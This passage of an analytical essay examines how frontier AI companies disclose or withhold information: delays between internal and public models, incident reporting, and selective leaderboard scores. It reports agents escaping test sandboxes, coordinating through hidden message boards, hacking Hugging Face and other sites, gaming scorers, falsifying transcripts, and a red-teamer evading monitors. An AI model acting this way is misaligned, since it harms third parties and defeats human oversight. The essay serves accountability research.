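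*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up paper by Longpre and others, proposes standard reports for AI flaws and a way to send them to every developer that might be affected. This would partly make up for the lack of a catalogue, and it suits jailbreaks well because they often transfer between models. Legal protection alone would do less, because although it would let more people look for jailbreaks and talk about them, a tester who had signed OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement would still have to keep quiet.

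## The interval between internal and public models

Outside testers can attack only the models that a company lets them use, and by then the company's own staff have usually had those models for weeks or months. Outsiders have to work out the length of that interval afterwards from system cards, leaks, interviews and occasional inspections.

### Which dates count

At least four dates can mark the start or end of a model's hidden period: when pretraining ends (the stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of text), when staff begin using some version of the model, when the company announces it, and when customers can use it. Two estimates of how long the same model was hidden can differ by months because they start from different dates.

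The GPT-4 and o1 intervals below are from *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The o3 dates are from Epoch AI's model data, and the first two Mythos dates are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
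| o1 | Earliest known existence, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announcement, July 2025 | Still unreleased on 28 August 2025 | More than 1 month |
| Mythos Preview | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Mythos class | First wide internal use, 24 February 2026 | General release of Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |

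GPT-4 needed further training and safety tests after pretraining ended, so OpenAI's staff did not have the finished product for the full seven months before its release. Some customers in Microsoft's India tests had also been using an early version without knowing it since at least November 2022.

OpenAI's o1 was its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. Q*, the internal project that led to o1, existed by November 2023, ten months before o1's public release. Ten months could understate how long OpenAI had o1's abilities before the public did, because Q* may be older, or overstate it, because the Q* of 2023 may have been much weaker than the finished o1.

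OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, so the public knew about the model but could not test it. The same was true of the system that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematics olympiad. In late August, its release was still months away, according to Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney's essay *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) in the online magazine AI Frontiers. The table therefore gives only a minimum interval for this model, just as RAND's data gave only minimums for exploits that were still secret.

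The table counts GPT-4's hidden period from the end of pretraining and Mythos's from wide internal use, so it doesn't show that hidden periods halved between the two models. If Mythos took two months to get from the end of pretraining to wide internal use, its hidden period counted from the end of pretraining would be five and a half months, not much shorter than GPT-4's seven.

The choice of cases is also biased in both directions. People remember GPT-4 and o1 because their delays were long, while a model released three weeks after staff first used it gets little attention. But the table also leaves out models that are still secret or were abandoned, because an interval is complete only when the company releases the model. Some of these missing models may have been hidden for longer than any in the table.

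### Three accounts of Mythos

Published accounts of how long Anthropic held back Mythos range from one month to more than four. They are mostly compatible.

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos's abilities that it held a 24-hour alignment review, a check for signs that the model might damage internal systems, before letting staff use it widely. It then made an early version available internally on 24 February. Shlegeris, who was asking how long the public had to wait for information about the model, says that Anthropic published test results one month after internal deployment. The system card is dated 7 April, so the wait was actually 42 days.

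Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the general release of Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after staff first had wide use of Mythos. Until then, the public could not use a model of that strength.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post from the group behind the forecasting scenario AI 2027, says that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for "4 months and counting". The post appears to date from late June, after Fable 5 had come out, but that release did not end the interval for Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, and Mythos Preview itself had never gone on general release.

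By the time of the post, the public could not use Fable 5 either, because of the export controls of 12 June. The government lifted the order 18 days later, on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, and DW, which put the suspension at about three weeks, both describe this period.

None of these intervals applies to hacking, the ability that made Mythos famous. Fable 5 has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and only a small number of trusted partners could use the version without them. The public could use a Mythos-class model on 9 June but still could not test how well it could break into a browser. The general release date is therefore a poor guide to when the public could examine the model's hacking ability.

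Mixing internal and public dates can also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a blog analysis, estimates from a graph that Mythos scored about eight points higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos 61 days later, which gives a pace of 48 points a year. Dating Mythos from its first internal use would give eight points in 19 days, or more than 150 a year. That figure is meaningless because Opus 4.6 was also used internally before its release, and because the version of Mythos that staff had in February was not the final one.

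### A crystal ball for 2.5 months

In spring 2026 Shlegeris tried to estimate how much outsiders miss. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball showing everything he would otherwise learn some months later. He guessed that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball showed him 2.5 months ahead. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

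This is an estimate of how much inside information helps someone trying to make AI safe, so it can't be compared directly with the intervals in the table. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable secrets concern how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how managers react to bad news, followed by knowledge of unreleased models. He also talks to company researchers all the time and hears rumours that most people don't, so a legislator or a journalist would presumably gain more than 2.5 months from the same job.

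Companies keep some projects secret from most of their staff, and Shlegeris guesses that being a technical employee closes only somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive. The people who decide when to release a model may therefore be further ahead of the public than his number suggests.

His main reason for a low number is competition. OpenAI could hold back GPT-4 because nobody else had anything as good, but a company that holds back a leading model for seven months now risks losing customers to a rival. He adds that insiders are often surprised too. ChatGPT's popularity surprised the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 was better than most staff at American companies seem to have expected.

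Shlegeris predicted that the insiders' advantage would shrink in the near term but might later grow much larger. He expected that if one company pulled well ahead, perhaps because its models were speeding up its own research, it would face less pressure to release them.

### Why companies might wait longer

Acharya and Delaney had made a stronger version of that argument the previous August. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and Acharya is an independent researcher. They argue that once a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, selling access to it gives competitors the same help. A company may then earn more by keeping the model to itself and using it to build the next one. If the next model is even better at research, the company has more reason to keep it, and some important systems may never be released.

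Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has since described this advantage in public. He wrote in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes his post, which says productivity rose so much that the team moved some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a model that customers could now buy, so six months may be an overestimate. OpenAI still released Astra, giving up the advantage, which fits Shlegeris's view quite well.

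Delaying a release in the name of safety can widen the gap between internal and public models, as can commercial secrecy. If a company or government holds back a model while the company keeps using it internally, development continues and the gap grows. AI Futures Notes argues that this is dangerous in itself, because the public and most of the government would be reacting to models that were months out of date. It tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

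The government's actions in June gave the argument some support, because competition can't shorten a delay that the government has ordered. Besides suspending Fable 5, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reported.

There are good reasons for some delays. Acharya and Delaney suggest using the period before public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos. AI Futures Notes concedes that delay probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, and names faster AI research by rivals as perhaps the biggest downside of releasing a model early. But it argues that sharing a model with a few partners provides only a small part of the benefit of a public release, because the public doesn't see what the model can do.

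About 50 organisations learned first-hand how capable Mythos was, and everyone else had to rely on what those organisations and Anthropic chose to report.

### The same delay can hide more

Both sides can be right, because one measures the gap in months and the other in capability. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's index rose by about 15.5 points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and by about 28.8 points a year afterwards. A steady delay of 2.5 months would have hidden about three points of progress at the old pace and would hide about six at the new one, so the public would be about twice as far behind in capability without anyone having become more secretive.

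METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate was also that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the increase.

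METR's report also has a chart that plots Anthropic's internal and public models on the same scale, so the gap between them can be measured directly. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* compares the two day by day from late February to late September 2026 and finds that the internal models were about 5 points ahead on average. The average was 5.4 points when he accounted for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable.

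Five points is almost four months of progress at 15.5 points a year and about two months at 28.8, which is close to Shlegeris's guess. This is the best public evidence on the size of the gap, but it covers only one company, and the conversion assumes that the index's scale didn't change between April and November.

The chart probably understates the lead of Anthropic's best-informed researchers, because it dates each internal model from when most employees could use it and leaves out any earlier period when only a small team had access. It also ends in September, before the events that have caused the most argument.

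### What came out in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that the companies were struggling to make the models safe enough to release, and that staff were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models internal for good, or even to stop training new ones.

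If this is accurate, Shlegeris's near-term forecast of a shrinking advantage has already failed, and his longer-term warning is coming true early. The number of sources makes it hard to dismiss, and the companies did little to contradict it in their replies. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

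However, the report gives no test scores, so "far more powerful" could mean five points on the index or twenty. The sample is also far from random, because employees who are frightened by a model have more reason to call a journalist than those who find it a modest improvement. Financial interest could also inflate the claim, since Anthropic is now a listed company and some investors will hear "too powerful to release" as good news.

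Insiders have been wrong about new models before. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as saying that staff made several claims of major research contributions by Mythos in the first weeks of internal use, and that the large wins they attributed to AI did not hold up. People who have just gotten a much better model may well overestimate it for a while. The sources who spoke to Axios could have been at the same stage.

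The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with what Mills describes as an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

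Readers can check a proof without access to the model or trust in the company that announced it, just as a buyer can weigh Grossman's diamond without trusting the seller. Selective reporting doesn't affect a proof's correctness either. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be valid even if Anthropic had tried the model on a thousand famous problems and announced only this success.

The selection matters when judging how good the model usually is. Outsiders would need to know how many problems it failed to solve, how much computing the search took and how much depended on Alpöge, who has described guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof also doesn't measure the difference in ability between the internal and public models. Measuring that would require giving a released Claude the same problem, guidance and budget. The proof shows only that the research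 version existed by a certain date, so the interval could have begun weeks or many months earlier.

Companies also choose which of their internal models' successes to make public. Mathematics is a convenient choice because a famous proof impresses people, doesn't help criminals and tells rivals little about how the company trained the model. An equally large advance in automating AI research would be far more useful to competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove information that could speed up other developers. The public may therefore have a fairly good idea of what internal models can do in mathematics but a poor idea of what they can do in the fields that worry governments most.

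Accidents are an exception to this control. Mills notes that unreleased models were also responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which no company would have arranged as a demonstration.

### How long a capability stays exclusive

A model's abilities can remain exclusive after release because its developer controls who uses it. That exclusivity ends when someone publishes a model of similar ability with open (downloadable) weights.

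Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model must have a higher estimated score than the model it is catching up with.

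The delay starts when the public can use a model, which is when the internal interval ends. Epoch AI's index also covers only models with enough public test results, and Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their best ones. Its four-month figure therefore leaves out the time a capability existed before public release. For a model like Mythos, the full period of exclusivity would be the three and a half months before Fable 5 plus another four to six, or about seven and a half to nine and a half months.

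More recent figures fit that estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, 177 days earlier, so Ergo seems to be about level with it. Models at roughly that level could therefore be downloaded just over nine months after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos, and possibly sooner, since Kimi is stronger than Ergo. These figures are based on general benchmarks, and an open model could match a closed model's scores without being as good at finding software flaws.

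Adding the two periods works only if the company releases the model. Shlegeris notes that open-weight developers probably rely heavily on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can't distill a model they can't access, so a longer hidden period may also delay when open models start to catch up.

A rival with its own frontier model doesn't have to wait for another company's release. The early checkpoint of Mythos that some evaluators tested was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. If the version that Anthropic's staff got on 24 February was similar, the public could use a competitor's equivalent 58 days later, well before Fable 5 came out. In that case, competition did more to end the secrecy than Anthropic's decision to release, much as Shlegeris would have predicted. Competition offers less protection against secrecy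 if, as the Axios report suggests, the leading companies all hold back their best models at the same time.

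## What inspections and log reviews reveal about agents inside companies

Companies can hide how they use a model as well as its existence. Much of this hidden use now involves agents, which may work for hours or days on code and systems that outsiders can't see. The public mostly hears about this work when someone has good results to report.

### The success stories

In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described how he had translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. In November, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, with an AI bill of about $120,000. The lead engineer thought the job would once have taken a team a year or two.

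These results are impressive, but readers can't calculate a success rate from them. A team whose agents produced an unusable rewrite would probably delete it and keep using the old program. Nobody outside the company would notice, and the team would have little reason to write about it. Even people inside the company may mistake other failures for ordinary bugs.

Rewrites are also an unusually favourable task for agents, because engineers can check the new program against the old one. METR found that agents inside AI companies could finish projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at tasks that needed strategic judgement. Successful rewrites are therefore poor evidence of how well agents perform other tasks.

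Developers publish little about the safety of the agents they sell. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. As in Dye's model, a reader can't tell whether these developers ran no tests or withheld the results. Agents that companies build for their own staff usually have no public documentation.

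Failures do become public when they are strange enough. An AI assistant that booked the wrong fitness class would not make the news, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) covers a man in Australia who asked his assistant to book a sold-out class and ended up with what Axios calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack.

### METR's assessment of four companies

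In early 2026 METR got much better access than outsiders usually have. It tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information on how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It also collected incidents of misbehaviour from system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests, in which agents sometimes cheated.

METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

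When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. That is reassuring only to the extent that the companies would have noticed such a case and told METR.

A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, a test that nobody could have run from outside the company. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. With that access, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Current models do their hard thinking in text that a monitor can read, so METR judged that they would find the same tricks very difficult.

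METR published only part of what it learned. It wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to METR's announcement as reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies did let through a conclusion unflattering to all four, so their approval did not keep out all the bad news. However, readers cannot compare the approved evidence with the rest, and the assessment does not cover companies that did not take part.

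METR's reassurance about hiding also applies only when somebody is investigating, so it doesn't indicate how long agents could go unnoticed when nobody is. OpenAI didn't understand what the agents there were doing until nearly ten weeks after their first unauthorised message.

### From one disclosure to the next

The public first heard of the case from the victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July 2026 that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could describe in some detail what the attacker had done, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

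Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own and that it had been testing their hacking skills with reduced safeguards. They had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and looked for ways to cheat on the test. On 28 July OpenAI added that these agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that agents in other evaluations had accessed a few more.

OpenAI's full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), came out on 26 August and described something considerably worse. Agents had left their first message for one another on 12 May, during training, and had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared software service. Staff rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the messages, and restarted the tests. The leaders handling the outage did not know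 about the message board, and by 8 July the agents had a new one.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company started on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, involving six runs and three models. The earliest dated from April. All three happened in tests run with Irregular, an outside testing firm, whose environment had internet access by mistake. In the most serious incident, Claude took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows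 of a real company's data.

Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third.

Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during one of its tests. OpenAI (2026) reported this on 4 August.

The UK government's AISI announced another case the same day. Its security team had discovered it independently after spotting unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI then began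 auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine the Hugging Face case. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at its offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

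OpenAI wrote in July that its models carried out the attack to get the test's solutions. METR later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, and that many had already concluded their tasks were impossible. In August, OpenAI still called looking up solutions a primary driver, so its account and METR's differ at least in emphasis.

On its first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample would tend to exaggerate how many agents took part, because agents that did not take part leave fewer signs. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that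 its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. Outsiders can rarely measure what is missing from a company's evidence.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI computing cluster. The investigators also agreed not to assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private report, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

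This evidence would have other weaknesses even if the company were fully open. The transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went uncaught for some time, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. The agents under investigation had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small-scale tests of the technique.

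METR's investigators say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Still, any inspector a company can turn away next time has a reason to be lenient, and most are unlikely to disclose that pressure.

### Traces on the open web

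In early September, volunteers began finding agent activity that no company had announced. Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the search that followed. Within about a week, researchers had linked the agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). Agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to one of them, a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

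These agents had permission to use the web, so a company that searched its logs only for escapes from isolated environments would have missed them. The volunteers could find agents that wrote on public pages, but not agents that misused a private database or a site with no public history.

On 9 October Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for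 all its internal evaluations.

These later cases show that the three incidents in the July review were a minimum for the company as a whole. The review had covered only cybersecurity evaluations, so the later cases don't show that it was careless.

### Unnoticed or withheld?

An incident can stay out of the public record because nobody noticed it or because the company kept it secret. The dates that the companies and AISI have given help to separate the two:

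| Case | Activity began | Someone noticed | Tester or developer made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's tests | April | 23 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 12 May | Late May (one team), 19 July (security) | 21 July |
| AISI's evaluation | 25 July | 28 July | 4 August |

The oldest of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three to four months. The company published it a week after finding it, so nearly all of the delay came from failing to detect it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, but doesn't give the sample's size. A random tenth would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a reviewer would still have had to recognise what had happened in it.

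OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Someone at the company had relevant evidence about eight weeks before the security team understood it, but the published account describes a failure to pass on a warning and gives no sign that anyone decided to hide it. Laws that require companies to report incidents can do little about such failures, because a company reports only what it recognises as an incident.

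All these dates come from the organisations themselves. No outsider has confirmed, for example, that Anthropic first learned of its incidents on 23 July. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an independent review with access to all the transcripts.

There is less evidence of deliberate concealment. Nolan reports that experts criticised OpenAI for not disclosing the German wiki, but the public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI knew about that site. OpenAI did know that the models involved were creating unauthorised message boards. Several researchers told METR in August that this had been happening since at least May, and METR published this in a footnote about a week before the Reuters story. The general pattern was therefore public, though few people would see it there, while the affected websites had to wait for volunteers. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in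 October, for reasons they dispute, may make other employees more cautious about talking to outsiders.

Anthropic and OpenAI had strong reasons to stay quiet. When Anthropic published its three incidents, both companies were preparing for stock market listings at valuations of more than $1 trillion each, as Nolan noted in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026). Anthropic still announced the break-ins, which at least two of the victims had not noticed.

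Jung and Kwon's model offers a partial explanation. After OpenAI's disclosure, people had reason to suspect every developer of something similar, and Anthropic's incidents looked milder than what they suspected. Anthropic's post lists several differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, and nearly all of them flatter Anthropic. The disclosure was still useful, and probably sincere, but the same announcement would have harmed Anthropic more if it had been the first company to make one.

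### What "tens of thousands" counts

On 26 September Axios published the largest number so far, in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). Sources said OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, including attempts to get around safeguards, escape test environments and hijack websites. Some attempts failed, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. Many had not yet become public.

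This number mixes real-world cases with tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour, so it does not measure how often AI agents misbehave. Mills gives an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. Anthropic had designed the task so that the model could not solve it without escaping. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tests would record 15,000 incidents without any harm to an outsider.

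Suppose the company's agents also complete 10 million ordinary jobs and misbehave in one out of 100,000. That adds 100 incidents to the 15,000 from testing, for a total of 15,100. If the company then halves its testing while its agents become ten times worse in ordinary use, the total falls by 44% to 8,500, even though incidents in ordinary use have risen from 100 to 1,000. A company could therefore make its number look better by testing less.

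The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident, or 700 if each participating agent counts, or more than 17,000 if each event in Hugging Face's log does. AISI's 19 actions came from 10 runs, and AISI says they clustered into a few connected behaviours. The article doesn't specify which unit its sources used, so "tens of thousands" could mean that many separate problems or a much smaller number of large ones.

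Even figures with a known denominator are hard to compare. Anthropic's review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, a rate almost 2,000 times as high. But AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and a very hard task, and it counted failed attempts. Most of the runs in Anthropic's review may never have had a working internet connection. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

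To turn the Axios number into a rate, the companies would have to report tests and ordinary use separately, give the number of runs in each, and use a fixed definition of an incident. They would also have to report what share of the logs they searched and how often their monitors catch incidents planted as a check, because otherwise a company that searches more thoroughly will appear to have worse agents.

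## Selective reporting in system cards, leaderboards and academic studies

As with incident counts, readers seldom know how many attempts lie behind a published test score. A company that tests 27 versions of a model and publishes the best score has not lied, but the score is probably too high.

### The best of 27

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents.

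In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million of these match-ups, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 random match-ups in early 2025 to find models that companies were testing under aliases. Meta had 27 such private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. A company could compare its variants' scores before choosing which one to release, and Arena published only the score of the released model.

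Luck alone makes the best of several scores too high. Suppose a company tests *n* equally good variants with a true score of *μ*, and chance in the voting gives each measured score a standard deviation of *σ*. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest score will on average be

$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \mu + c_n\sigma$$

where *c* is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a true score of 1,200 and a *σ* of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants will score about 1,220.

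Variants usually differ in quality too. If the standard deviation is 20 points for their true scores, it is 22.4 for their measured scores, and the highest of 27 measured scores averages 1,245. Real differences account for four fifths of the variance, so the winner's true score averages 1,236. The company has found a better variant but overstates its score by 9 points on average.

| Variants tested | Best score if all are equally good | Best score if quality varies | Winner's true score if quality varies |
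|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,213 | 1,210 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 1,234 | 1,228 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 1,245 | 1,236 |
| 50 | 1,222 | 1,250 | 1,240 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

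Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. They do, and chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that can choose the higher score benefits from luck whether or not the gap is statistically significant.

The typical gain for companies is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues give two incompatible figures from simulations: about 100 points from 10 variants, and about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, the scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. Arena objected that the spread in the original simulation was arbitrary, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That implies a standard deviation of only 5 points, roughly what chance in the voting would produce if all 50 variants were equally good. Arena's figure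 therefore seems to leave out real differences between variants. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model suggests that these differences can matter more than chance.

Arena also said that the effect of luck fades as new votes come in, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Both points are fair. In the table, new votes would bring the best of 27 down from 1,245 to 1,236. But a rival that submitted only one variant from an equally good set would still average 1,200. The remaining 36-point gap also reflects what Arena's voters like, which may differ from general ability.

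The two sides also disagree about access. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and lets any provider test as many variants as capacity allows. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs and suspect that only some providers knew they could run them. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Google DeepMind disputed some of the paper's numbers, according to Particle.news' *LM Arena Defends Chatbot Arena Benchmark Amid Transparency Concerns*.

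In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. This disappointed Willison, because a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release, and the public never learns how the others did. Arena later said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the mark, even though luck alone could add 15 points in the example.

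### Small leads and leaked questions

On many leaderboards, the gaps between neighbouring models are too small to show which model is better, even without hidden variants. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant.

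For the few clear leads, the paper calculates how many hidden variants it would take to make the lead unconvincing. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong and so offer fewer chances for a lucky score. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants require the same statistical threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. The top model's lead on the first version of the leaderboard would remain convincing with 13 to 17 hidden variants under two of the paper's assumptions, but not with 27. The paper doesn't claim that anyone tested hidden variants there, and outsiders can't tell from the published scores.

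Companies can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can raise scores on a similar test, but not how much any company has gained on Arena itself.

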